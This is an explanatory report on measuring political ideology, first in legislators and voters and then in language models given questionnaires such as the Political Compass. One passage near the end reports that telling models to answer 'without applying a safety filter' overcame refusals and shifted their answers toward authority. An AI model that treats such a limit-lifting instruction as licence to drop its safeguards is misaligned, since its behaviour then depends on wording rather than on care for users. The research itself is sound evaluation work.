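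Standard methods for placing legislators on a left-right axis assume that the chance of a yes vote only rises, or only falls, as one moves along the axis. If a left-wing Democrat keeps voting with Republicans, these methods tend to place her closer to them. NOMINATE, one such method, ranked Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than about 90% of House Democrats in the Congress of 2019 to 2020. Yet she is known as one of the most left-wing members, and she has said publicly that she often votes against her party because its bills do not go far enough.

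*Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) compares NOMINATE with scores that draw on several kinds of data. Both show that more moderate members vote against their party more often, but the link looks stronger with NOMINATE because NOMINATE uses the same votes to measure both moderation and disloyalty.

The remedy is to let support peak in the middle and fall on both sides. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery do this with an unfolding model, which allows people to disagree with a proposal from the left or from the right. Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, developed another version, in which each vote has one yes position and a no position on either side of it. In its simplest form, the chance of a yes vote is:

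exp(−a²) / [exp(−a²) + exp(−b²) + exp(−c²)]

Here a is the member's distance from the bill, and b and c are the member's distances from the two "no" positions. Suppose the bill is at 0 and the "no" positions are at −2 and +2. A moderate at 0 has a 96% chance of voting yes, a member at −1 or +1 has a 50% chance, and a member at either extreme has a 2% chance.

With this change, both studies place Ocasio-Cortez and her allies among the most liberal Democrats. Lei and Rodriguez also found that their model fits House votes from 1987 to 2022 better than a standard model does, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery estimate that nearly 17% of House roll calls in 2019 and 2020 had a pattern that standard methods cannot represent. In the House and Senate, across the Congresses from 2007 to 2020, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

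Surveillance votes can also unite members at both ends of the left-right axis. The LegBranch analysis *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* tested several explanations for the 2013 vote at once and found that liberals were more likely to support the amendment, but so were members far from the centre in either direction. Party made no separate difference. Both ends wanted to stop the collection of phone records, rather than voting together for opposite reasons.

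A defender of the left-right axis has a good argument that it still predicts these votes. If members at both ends of the axis oppose surveillance and those in the middle support it, a member's distance from the centre, rather than their direction from it, predicts their vote, and no second dimension is necessary.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's own work suggests a problem with that argument. In tests on simulated votes with a second dimension, their model usually measured the first dimension correctly, without mistaking the second for a curve on the first. But they acknowledge an exception if the second dimension is itself related to how extreme legislators are, as loyalty to party leaders might be. Distrust of the security services could also be related to extremity. A curve on one axis and a separate surveillance dimension could then fit the votes about equally well.

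The LegBranch analysis offers some evidence for a separate dimension. It covered 135 members who had also voted on the Patriot Act, the law that expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001. Of those who had voted against the Act, 85% supported the Amash amendment, while 65% of those who had voted for the Act opposed the amendment. The earlier vote helped to predict the later one even after the analysis controlled for party, ideology and distance from the centre. Many members evidently held a fairly stable view of surveillance that their place on the left-right axis did not capture. However, the sample is small and consists only of members who had been in Congress for 12 years.

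A bill can also draw opposition from both ends of the surveillance debate. In mid-April 2026, Republican leaders proposed a five-year renewal with language about warrants. Some Republicans opposed it because the reforms were too weak, while others, on the Intelligence Committee, opposed it because they wanted no reforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat* (2026). An unfolding model with only a left-right axis would struggle to tell these two groups of Republicans apart, because they disagreed about surveillance.

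### How much the voting record can settle

A single left-right dimension still predicts the large majority of votes in Congress, and most of the roll calls that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery examined fit the standard pattern. The unfolding models, which correct the standard model's worst errors, also use a single dimension. Even the renewal of Section 702, often cited as an issue that crosses party lines, had become nearly a party-line vote by June 2026. A left-right score is still the most useful single piece of information for predicting a member's upcoming votes.

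But a left-right model that predicts 88% of votes correctly can still fail completely on a small subject. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery analysed 846 House roll calls from a single two-year Congress. If five of these had been about surveillance and a model had got every member's vote on them wrong, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.6 percentage points. The 2013 and 2024 votes on restricting surveillance show that the left-right axis does fail on some small subjects.

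Polarisation can also make politics look simpler than it is. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, simulated legislators whose preferences had various numbers of dimensions, then analysed their votes with the usual methods. When the parties were far apart, the results misleadingly suggested that only a few dimensions were needed. If Democrats and Republicans differ on taxes, abortion and guns, party predicts votes on all three, even if members' views on these issues are only weakly related within each party.

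Party leaders also influence the voting record because they have a large say over what reaches the floor. LegBranch's *Polarization is an output of our process* argues that NOMINATE scores reflect what Congress votes on much more than what legislators think. Leaders have reason to block proposals that would split their party or let a minority of its members win with help from the other side. If they block enough of these, the remaining votes will make the parties look more united and further apart than their members are.

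After the tie in 2024, Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, tried again to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. The House Rules Committee's *Vote No. 280* records a 6 to 6 tie on whether to let the full House vote on the amendment, so it never reached the floor in that bill. All four Democrats and two Republicans voted to allow the floor vote, and six Republicans voted against it. NOMINATE uses only votes of the full House or Senate, so this cross-party alliance did not affect anyone's score.

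The committee vote is poor evidence that the warrant requirement had also become partisan, even though every Democrat was on the same side. Members were voting on whether to allow an amendment, which the minority party often favours whatever the subject, and most of the majority's members on this committee follow the Speaker. None of the three 2026 bills discussed here that reached a recorded floor vote gave the House a direct vote on the 2024 warrant rule. The record therefore shows that renewal became partisan, but not whether the warrant requirement did.

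Leaders can also produce agreement that means little. In 2013, the House voted 409 to 12 for an amendment that kept the existing surveillance programme, then split almost in half minutes later on the rival Amash amendment. Stanford CIS (2013) argues that the first vote gave members political cover by letting them say they had responded to public concern without changing anything. Taken alone, that vote would overstate the consensus on surveillance.

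NOMINATE leaves out some of the agreement that does reach the floor, because Poole and Rosenthal excluded roll calls in which fewer than 2.5% of voters were on the losing side. This makes sense for their purpose, since a unanimous vote cannot help to place anyone on the scale, but it means that the scores contain almost no information about what both parties accept.

Party leaders do not have complete control. The Speaker did not want the 2024 warrant amendment, according to NOTUS, but it came within one vote of passing. In 2013, Boehner allowed a House vote on an amendment he opposed. The agenda argument gives good reason to think that roll calls understate how often members agree across party lines, but it does not show by how much. Surveys avoid this problem because party leaders do not choose the questions.

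## What surveys show about how people combine their views

Surveys show how closely the opinions of ordinary citizens follow the left-right axis. These citizens make up nearly all of a chatbot's users, and some of them rarely think about politics.

### How well one opinion predicts another

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) uses the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts their others. In a population with high constraint, someone who opposes expanding Social Security is likely to oppose nationalising industries and steeply progressive taxes too.

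Converse measured constraint in 1958 among candidates for the US Congress and a sample of the national electorate. Both groups answered similar questions on four domestic issues (employment, aid to education, federal housing and fair employment practices) and three foreign policy issues (economic aid, military commitments abroad and isolationism). He calculated a coefficient for each pair of issues, where 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it helps as much as possible.

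| Average coefficient between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic issue and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The coefficient compares people two at a time. The candidates' coefficient of 0.53 means that when two candidates gave different answers on both of two domestic issues, the one further to the left on the first was also further to the left on the second about 77% of the time. For the public, whose coefficient was 0.23, the figure was about 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

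The last row is the hardest to reconcile with a left-right label. In 1958, a voter's preferred party revealed very little about their position on any of these issues, although a candidate's party was a reasonable guide.

The public also combined some views differently from politicians. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active role abroad, and both positions counted as liberal at the time. Voters who favoured federal aid were slightly less likely to favour an active role abroad, so using the politicians' pattern to predict voters' views would have been less accurate than assuming no connection. Test-writers could make the same mistake when they decide which answers are left-wing, because their idea of which views belong together probably comes from politicians and commentators.

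Converse thought that most constraint comes from other people and very little from logic. A few people work out a set of positions that seem to form a whole, and others adopt it as a package. The packages can change a great deal. By the 1960s the American temperance movement looked like a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important alliances with the urban left.

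People who have not learned which political views usually go together can combine them more freely. Converse noted that Americans who wanted more government welfare services also tended to be keener on cutting taxes, even if that meant postponing important things. In 1960, only about 17% of the public had a broad understanding of the difference between liberal and conservative, and 37% had no clear idea what the terms meant. Many of the rest thought the difference was mainly about whether to spend or save government money.

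These figures are more than sixty years old, and later research has challenged the view of the public they support. Wattenberg (2019), in *The Changing Nature of Mass Belief Systems*, argues that the share of Americans whose views are constrained by ideology has risen dramatically since Converse wrote. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that accounts of the public as unstable and incoherent were overstated in the first place. A left-right score should therefore work better on today's voters than it would have in 1958, though how much better depends on what one wants to predict.

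### How much of an opinion the axis explains

When a person's answer doesn't match their place on the left-right axis, they may firmly hold an unusual combination of views, or they may have no firm view on the issue and answer differently next month. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a single survey.

Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018), in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, separated them with a survey that put the same policy questions to Americans in January and February 2014. David Broockman, a political scientist, had collected the data. Some 1,137 people took part in the first round and 513 of them in the second. The model behind the analysis divides each answer into three parts:

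answer = b × position + personal view + noise

The position is the person's place on the left-right axis, and b is how strongly the issue depends on it. The personal view is the person's own departure from what the axis predicts, and it stays the same in both rounds. The noise is whatever changes between them. With positions scaled to a variance of 1, the axis accounts for this share of the differences between answers:

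b² / (b² + variance of personal views + variance of noise)

Averaged over the issues, the left-right axis accounted for 14% of the variation, stable personal views for 42% and instability for 45%. (The figures are rounded.)

A rough calculation shows what 14% means in practice. Suppose a yes-or-no question splits people evenly and has these average shares, and that positions and views follow a bell curve. Someone who knew only which half of the axis a person was on would guess that person's answer correctly about 62% of the time. Removing all the noise would raise this to only about 67%. Noise from careless or changeable answers is a large part of the data, but it is not the main reason the axis predicts single opinions badly.

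The axis explained some groups' views much better than others'. It explained 23% of the variation among respondents who knew more than average about politics and 12% among the others. Among state legislators who answered a companion survey, it explained 55%, compared with 15% among citizens on the same issues. The less informed half also had a somewhat different axis. Views on guns and unions were the best predictors of their other views, but were some of the worst predictors among the better informed.

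The answer options also affect how much of the variation the axis explains. Broockman's questions had a range of options, with the status quo in the middle, each party's typical position on either side, and more extreme policies beyond. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged all the options on each side into one, the axis explained 20% of the variation instead of 14%. People are more consistent about which direction they want policy to move than about how far it should go. Many tests of language models only record whether the model agrees or disagrees, so 20% may be the fairer comparison.

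The sample was small and probably better informed than the public, and all the issues were prominent. The article suggests that using informed respondents and prominent issues would, if anything, make the axis look more useful than it is. However, the survey dates from 2014, and some of the instability may come from people changing their minds for good reasons in the weeks between the two rounds.

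### Who is in the middle of the axis

People, like models, can score in the middle of a left-right test because they are moderate or because they hold strong left-wing views on some issues and strong right-wing views on others. These two groups would want very different answers from a chatbot. Political scientists disagree about which group is larger.

In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) argues that ideology scores measure how consistently a person's preferred policies fall on the liberal or the conservative side, not how moderate those policies are. A person who wants to abolish all restrictions on abortion and deport every undocumented immigrant could score in the middle, though neither position is moderate. Legislators' scores make them look more extreme than citizens, but the policies they prefer turned out to be about as moderate as those citizens prefer.

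The same survey found that, on a typical issue, only 18% of respondents supported a policy more moderate than both parties' positions. People with a mixture of liberal and conservative views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives.

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about the axis, using answers from 285,485 Americans. They sorted respondents into three types. The first type holds views that follow the left-right axis, as in Downs's theory. The second holds genuine views that the axis describes poorly. People of the third type answer as if at random, perhaps because they are not paying attention. Earlier work had often treated people in the middle as a single group. The article cites Treier and Hillygus (2009), for example, for the idea that these people's ideological views pull them in different directions.

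The method takes into account which questions a person answers conservatively as well as how many. Suppose that, of three questions, the first gets the fewest conservative answers and the third gets the most. Someone who gives a conservative answer only to the third fits the axis and is probably centre-left. Someone who gives a conservative answer only to the first does not fit, because a person conservative enough for that question should also have been conservative on the other two. A simple average would give both people the same score, because each gave one conservative answer out of three.

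With real surveys, the computer has to work out the order of the questions and allow for mistakes, which it does by comparing three formulas for the chance of a given answer. For people who fit the axis, the chance depends on their position, as in the item response model used to test language models. For people with genuine views off the axis, each question has its own fixed chance, the same for everyone of that type. For inattentive people, the chance is always 50%. The computer then calculates the probability that each respondent belongs to each type.

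This method classified 72.8% of respondents as fitting the left-right axis, 20.7% as holding genuine views that do not fit it, and 6.5% as inattentive. Even among people with scores near the average, more than half usually fit the axis. Fowler and colleagues conclude that many people who appear moderate do hold moderate views.

The best evidence that the article's method identifies true moderates comes from two survey questions on the minimum wage, one proposing to abolish it and the other to raise it to $15 an hour. A true moderate should reject both, and those the method classified as moderates were much more likely to do so than other respondents. The article reports a similar pattern across the rest of the survey's 133 questions.

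Moderates also matter in elections, because their votes in House races responded four to five times as strongly to the candidates' ideologies as the votes of liberals and conservatives did. A truly centrist model would therefore suit a sizeable and influential part of the public.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, a reply to the paper of the same title, argue that the method greatly overstates how many people fit the axis. Both had worked on the studies that reached the opposite conclusion, so they were not neutral, but their main objection is geometric. The method represents people who fit the axis by a line and people with other genuine views by a single point, and a line passes close to far more people than a point does. If someone who is liberal on economic questions and conservative on social ones is near the point, someone with the opposite combination will be far from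 it. The method will then probably count the second person as fitting the axis and place them in the middle of it.

Researchers tested this classification method on invented respondents whose true views they knew. In one group of 5,000, each person's views in 15 policy areas were unrelated to one another. In a second group, views depended partly on ideology, and in a third they depended entirely on it. All three groups answered 75 questions. The method classified three-quarters of the first group as fitting the left-right axis, although none of them did. It also labeled people in that group as moderates about twice as often as people in the other groups.

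This seriously weakens the 72.8% figure but affects the minimum-wage result much less. Broockman and Lauderdale themselves recommend asking several questions about the same issue to identify moderates, and the two minimum-wage questions do that, though only for one issue.

The two sides' estimates also measure partly different things, since one is a share of people and the other is a share of the variation in their answers. Fowler and colleagues allow for people who fit the axis overall but depart from it on particular issues. The axis could therefore be the best short summary of most people's politics and still be a poor guide to what they think about marijuana. That summary may be enough for a researcher who wants to rank chatbots from left to right, but not for one who wants to know whether a chatbot favours legalisation.

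### Several dimensions or weak constraint

When one axis predicts opinions poorly, adding another helps only if the views that the first axis misses are related to one another. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, point out that researchers had often confused weak constraint with the presence of several dimensions.

Their method uses cross-validation, which generally means hiding some of the answers, fitting a model to the rest and seeing how well it predicts the hidden ones. The researcher repeats this with different numbers of dimensions. If a second dimension improves the predictions, it describes something real; otherwise, the remaining differences have no pattern that it can use. The invented figures below show how three populations might differ. With no dimensions, the model guesses the most common answer to each question.

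| Invented population | No dimensions | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong constraint, one dimension | 60% correct | 90% | 90% |
| Strong constraint, two dimensions | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Weak constraint, one dimension | 60% | 66% | 66% |

A left-right score predicts people's views poorly in both the second and the third population. Adding a second axis fixes this in the second population but doesn't help in the third, where people hold many views that can't be predicted from their other views.

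Marble and Tyler found that American politicians and the public both have one-dimensional preferences, but that politicians' views are more constrained, meaning more tightly organised along that dimension. They also found that differences in agendas and incentives do not seem to explain this contrast, even though party leaders may well keep awkward votes off the floor of Congress.

This partly supports the case for the left-right axis, since it suggests that there is no undiscovered second axis of comparable importance. But it also indicates that the left-right axis leaves a lot out.

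Lauderdale and colleagues found that a second dimension helped more. Adding one raised the share of variation that ideology explained from 14% to 24% and left instability unchanged. The disagreement may come from the choice of issues or from the method, because cross-validation counts an extra dimension as useful only if it helps predict answers that the model has not seen. About 55% of the variation was stable, so even by this higher estimate, two dimensions accounted for somewhat less than half of people's stable views. By the same rough calculation as before, someone using two dimensions could guess a stable yes-or-no view correctly about 73% of the time, up from 67% with one dimension.

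Fowler and colleagues also added a second dimension and found that fewer people had views that did not fit. They suggest that many of the people who did not fit may be liberal on economic policy and conservative on social policy, or hold a similar mix of views. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that the method was bound to give this result, because a plane passes close to even more people than a line does.

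Britain has a different party system, but views there also often don't form the usual packages. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on repeated surveys of the same British voters, finds that some people organise their opinions by ideology, some have few meaningful opinions, and many hold real opinions in unusual combinations. It finds that this last group's opinions significantly affect how they vote, and so calls electoral politics "highly multidimensional". In this report's terms, that is closer to weak constraint than to a second axis, because an axis has to explain views on many issues at once.

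### Drugs, sentencing and civil liberties

Marijuana is the clearest example in these surveys of an issue on which people have firm views that the left-right axis does not predict. In the 2014 data, answers were most stable on marijuana, immigration, gay rights and health. Lauderdale and colleagues say that a one-dimensional summary of a person's other positions predicts almost nothing about their views on marijuana and immigration. Views on Medicare, taxes, Social Security and health, which all concern the size of government, followed the axis most closely.

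This makes it unlikely that marijuana was a party-line issue in 2014, but it does not prove that the issue was cross-cutting, because the left-right axis can also be of little help in predicting views on a consensus issue. Telling the two apart would require knowing what share of each party took each side.

The 2014 results also don't show where marijuana stands now. Immigration had the same profile as marijuana in 2014, but by 2026 a national deportation effort had very little support in any of the left-leaning groups that Kiley and colleagues described. The pattern for marijuana could also have changed since 2014, in either direction, and a question about medical use may divide people differently from one about shops that sell marijuana for recreational use.

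Views on sentencing and policing follow the left-right axis more closely than one might expect. Fowler and colleagues report answers to several questions on these topics from surveys in 2016, 2017 and 2018. The table shows the share in favour of each policy among the most liberal, middle and most conservative thirds of the people whom the method placed on the axis. The last column shows the difference between the most liberal and most conservative thirds.

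| Policy | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 4% | 48% | 94% | 90 points |
| Ban assault weapons | 93% | 70% | 26% | 67 points |
| Stop governments publishing gun owners' names | 41% | 58% | 81% | 40 points |
| "Three strikes" prison sentences | 72% | 87% | 95% | 23 points |
| Body cameras for police | 93% | 90% | 76% | 17 points |

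These gaps are between ideological groups. The gaps between parties would probably be smaller, since each party also includes moderates and people whose views do not fit the left-right axis.

Three-strikes laws, which impose much longer sentences on people who keep committing serious crimes, were supported by at least 72% of each of the three groups and by 94% of people with genuine views off the axis. Only the inattentive rejected them, and they were a small part of the sample, so neither party probably contained a large camp opposed to these laws. Body cameras had similarly broad support. Opposition to both policies came disproportionately from one end of the axis, but by the definitions used here both are close to consensus issues.

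A left-right test could still miss a serious lean on either issue. A chatbot that always argued against three-strikes sentences would disagree with 72% of liberals and 95% of conservatives. Even if the test counted its answer as left-wing, that would be one mildly left-wing answer among many, and the score would not show how few people shared the view.

The proposal about gun owners' names divided liberals (41% to 59%) more than conservatives, about four in five of whom wanted to stop publication. The similar item in Wachter and colleagues' test of language models partly measures attitudes to guns, so it is a poor substitute for a surveillance question.

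YouGov's 2026 question about monitoring gun owners is the clearest cross-cutting case among civil-liberties questions. Its question about collecting phone and internet data came closer to dividing only Republicans.

In 1964, Converse discussed studies by Prothro and Grigg, among others, which had found that most Americans supported familiar principles of freedom and tolerance. This support quickly became unclear when the questions turned to specific cases. Converse thought people honestly held both opinions and did not connect them. Testers could likewise find a consensus if they ask a chatbot whether it values privacy, but a cross-cutting dispute if they ask about a particular search without a warrant.

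### What this means for tests of AI models

A second axis is worth adding to a test of AI models if the researcher wants to distinguish, say, economic from social conservatism. It summarises many answers in one extra number, and some survey evidence suggests that it captures real disagreements. But there is little reason to expect it to show a model's position on marijuana or warrantless searches. If people's views on those issues do not follow from their other views, a researcher cannot infer which side a model takes from its other answers, so the test has to ask about each issue directly and report the answer separately.

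Asking a model about every issue would take a lot of work. Researchers could start with issues on which many people hold stable views that the left-right axis does not predict, because a model that leans one way on these issues would disagree with people who have thought about them and are unlikely to change their minds. Issues on which most answers change within weeks, as they did for unions in 2014, are a lower priority.

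Language models may not resemble the average voter, though. If a model's answers on different issues were as closely correlated as a politician's, they could be fairly predictable from a short left-right quiz, even on issues that divide the public in unpredictable ways. Survey data about people cannot show whether models are like this.

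## What political questionnaires reveal when models answer them

Researchers can check how strongly a model's answers on different political issues correlate by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The most popular choice is the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz from 2001. Because it has two axes, it seems better suited than a left-right score to a model that takes a side on surveillance but not on taxes.

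### How the Political Compass Test works

The test consists of 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed" and "All authority should be questioned". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each, with no neutral option (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). Their answers produce an economic score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to +10 (authoritarian).

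Three of the statements are about drugs or civil liberties: that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, that counter-terrorism has led to excessive limits on civil liberties, and that only wrongdoers need to worry about official surveillance. Judging by their subjects, all three count toward the social score.

The website does not publish its scoring formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and finding weights that reproduced the scores. Their version was typically off by about 0.003 points on answers they had held back. They found that 18 statements count toward the economic score, 43 toward the social score and one toward neither. An earlier reconstruction counted 17 economic and 45 social statements.

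Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a social statement moves the social score by 0.47 points on average, and by no more than 0.57. This fits the length of the scale, since 43 × 0.47 is about 20. Suppose a model has a social score of −5 and gives the strongest civil-liberties answer to both of the statements on counter-terrorism and surveillance. A second model gives the opposite answers to those two and identical answers to everything else. Its score is:

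−5 + 2 × 0.47 ≈ −4.1

Both models count as clearly libertarian. The second could go much further, because the test has four more statements about criminal punishment, including one on the death penalty. If it also took the toughest line on these and on marijuana, it would have changed seven answers:

−5 + 7 × 0.47 ≈ −1.7

A model that supported surveillance, the death penalty and a ban on marijuana would still be in the libertarian half of the map.

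A difference of 0.9 points may be large enough to measure, but the score wouldn't show that surveillance had caused it, because different answers about spanking children and abstract art would have much the same effect. The second axis therefore reveals little more about a model's stance on surveillance than a left-right axis does.

### Three questionnaires and 33 models

Two similar quizzes have more axes. SapplyValues separates attitudes to authority from cultural values, and 8values has four axes. The table compares how the three quizzes cover civil liberties and drugs.

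| Questionnaire | Statements | Scale closest to civil liberties | Statements on surveillance or security | Scale that includes drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass | 62 | Social (43 statements) | 2 | Social |
| SapplyValues | 46 | Authority (15 statements) | 4 | Cultural |
| 8values | 70 | Civil (14 statements) | 2 | Civil |

Of the three quizzes, SapplyValues devotes the largest share of a scale to surveillance. But its statements are very general. Someone who wanted a warrant for every search could still agree with the one that it is "sometimes" right for a government to spy on citizens to combat extremists and terrorists. None of the three quizzes has a question about warrants, or about who is being monitored, which made a large difference in the YouGov surveys.

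In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues gave all three questionnaires to 33 models. Of these, 26 answered each questionnaire ten times with the same instructions, and the other seven answered it with ten different wordings of the request. The models had to reply with only a code for one of the permitted answers.

On the Political Compass, 31 of the 33 models were on the libertarian left. The exceptions were Command R, which was slightly authoritarian, and Grok 4.1 Fast, which was on the economic right. The table shows average scores for five of the 26 models that took the tests repeatedly. Positive scores on SapplyValues mean more support for authority, and scores above 50 on 8values mean more support for liberty.

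| Model | Compass economic | Compass social | SapplyValues authority | 8values liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | +1.7 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | +1.3 | 72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −4.6 | −5.5 | +1.4 | 60 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | −4.4 | 68 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 46 |

Whether a typical model leans toward liberty or authority depends on the questionnaire. Of the 26 models, 25 were libertarian on the Compass and 23 were on the liberty side of 8values, but 21 were on the authority side of SapplyValues, most of them only slightly.

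Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that the Compass's social axis reflects cultural values more than attitudes to authority. The Compass's economic scores closely matched those of the other two questionnaires, with correlations of about 0.9. Its social scores, however, were almost unrelated to the SapplyValues authority scores (a correlation of 0.05) and much more closely related to SapplyValues' measure of cultural progressivism (−0.64, meaning that more libertarian models were also more progressive). A model could then score as libertarian because its answers accept gay adoption and sex outside marriage, regardless of its answers about the security services.

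The Compass's statements make this plausible, since they put religion, sex, schooling and surveillance on one scale. But the 8values results suggest that SapplyValues could be the test that differs from the other two. The civil scale on 8values is also meant to measure attitudes to authority. Its liberty scores have a correlation of about 0.8 with libertarian scores on the Compass, calculated from the 26 models' published averages. They barely correlate with scores on the SapplyValues authority scale.

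The questionnaire's wording may be the reason. Several statements on its authority scale are about whether there should be more than a minimal government, for example whether society needs structure and bureaucracy. Most models probably agree that it does, as would many people who strongly oppose surveillance. The authority scale was also the least stable of the nine in both parts of the audit. When the wording of the request varied, differences between models explained 73% of the variation in authority scores, compared with at least 96% on every other scale.

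The audit therefore shows that scales with similar names can measure different things, but not which of them is right about authority.

### Whether one axis is too few for models

Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that single-axis tests are insufficient, but some of their evidence is weak. They sorted the models into two groups and found that the groups were more distinct on the four scales of 8values than on the Compass's two. In an appendix, they also tried three to nine groups, and each time the groups were more distinct on the Compass. In any case, how neatly models fall into groups doesn't show how many axes are needed to describe them.

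The confusion over authority is a reason to distrust the second axis of a popular test, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because a researcher could just as well drop that axis and keep the economic one, on which all three questionnaires agree.

The scores themselves are better evidence that one axis is not enough, because a model's economic score only partly predicts its social score. Among the 26 models, the correlation between the two Compass scores is about 0.65, so the economic score accounts for roughly 42% of the variation in social scores. Chance explains little of the rest, because a model's social score changed very little from one run to the next. GPT-5 and Grok 4 have nearly the same social score but are five points apart on economics. A one-axis test would exaggerate how different they are if it measured only economics, and would miss the difference if it measured only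 social views.

A single axis could still be defended, since it need not be the economic one. The best single line through the 26 points, running from the libertarian left toward the authoritarian right, captures about 82% of the variation in the two scores. Grok 4 accounts for much of the remaining variation. Without it, the correlation between the scores rises to about 0.84, and the line captures 92% of the variation. On this test, the other 25 models differ mainly in their position along the same diagonal.

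So models may be a little like politicians, whose views are more tightly organised than the public's. But each of the two scores is a total of many answers, and totals can correlate even when individual answers do not. Debevc and colleagues examined individual answers from eight models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Even in Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma they tested, only about 70% of the answers to social statements pointed in the libertarian direction. If surveillance were among the exceptions, the model's overall libertarian score would not show it.

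### How wording, language and format change the scores

The differences between models would mean little if the scores depended mostly on how the researcher asked the questions. Researchers usually defend the Compass on practical grounds. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the test reduces complex beliefs to two numbers and forces a choice, but presents it as a consistent way to compare many models. It also cites Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on a range of political tests.

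Röttger and colleagues provided the best-known early evidence against relying on these scores. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed used instructions that forced the model to pick one of the four answers. Without such an instruction, none of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer to every statement, and four gave none. In a sample of the unusable replies, 63% gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice can therefore produce a position the model would not otherwise take.

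Small changes in wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5's social score moved from −1.9 to −4.4 when the prompt asked for its opinion of each statement instead of how it perceived the statement. Across ten such wordings, it gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

Newer models seem to answer more consistently. In the second part of Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, seven models were tested with ten prompt openings based on the earlier ones, and their social scores typically varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points around each model's average. The improvement may come from better models or from the strict answer format, which stayed the same throughout.

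Changing more than the opening phrase has larger effects. Debevc and colleagues tested each of their models with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels, option order and other details. Language alone often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points, more than reversing the answer to a typical social statement would. The order of the options can matter even more. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would get a social score of about +4.4 and look authoritarian without responding to the content of any statement.

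They corrected for this by reversing the options and their labels and averaging the results, which gives a model that ignores the statements a score of zero. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, was near the centre of the map, but its answers leaned one way or the other no more consistently than chance, so it would be wrong to call it a centrist.

A questionnaire's instructions can easily make models appear more supportive of authority. In one test, they told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In English conversations, this raised the social score of every version they tested by between 0.6 and 3.1 points. One of the largest changes was greater agreement that a one-party state has the advantage of avoiding arguments that delay progress. Few users would give a chatbot such an instruction, but a researcher who uses one to overcome refusals can also change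 the answers.

Training can also shift the scores in ways that are hard to interpret as political. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave four small models further training on either political or neutral text and collected 2,693 test results. Each model learned four kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions, from both types of text. The neutral text significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 cases, and the political text in 13 of 16. The same thing happened on 8values. Settings that control how a model picks its words made little difference.

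Reading neutral text would not normally change a person's views on marijuana, so these results cast doubt on whether the score measures stable beliefs. However, with this many test results, even a small change can be statistically significant. The models were also much smaller than the leading chatbots, whose answers may change less easily.

### Whether a better questionnaire would help

Some of these problems come from the Compass itself. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Only a Little to the Left* that the selection and testing of the test's statements are poorly documented. They also object to loaded wording and to irrelevant statements, such as one about astrology. They built an alternative from questions in the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and compared the two tests on 11 models with 30 versions of each prompt.

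Their measure corrects for models that agree with almost anything. For each side, it takes the share of that side's statements a model agrees with and subtracts the share it disagrees with. It then combines the results:

bias = (result for right-wing statements − result for left-wing statements) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 10%, a net agreement of 0.7. It also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, a net agreement of −0.3. Its bias score is (−0.3 − 0.7) / 2 = −0.5, a moderate lean to the left. A model that agreed with every statement would score zero.

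The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly. They agreed on which of two models was further left about 85% of the time on economic issues (a rank correlation of 0.71) and 80% of the time on cultural ones (0.60). GPT-3.5 in particular looked more left-wing on the Compass than on the academic survey.

GPT-3.5 agreed with a Compass statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as a right-wing answer. It also agreed with a survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as a left-wing answer. Many people hold both views. A questionnaire that included only one of these statements would give a misleading picture of the model's position on welfare.

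A better survey does not solve the problem of cross-cutting issues, because Faulborn and colleagues still had to label every statement as left or right. They suggest that researchers could split future measures by topic.

### What a single answer is worth

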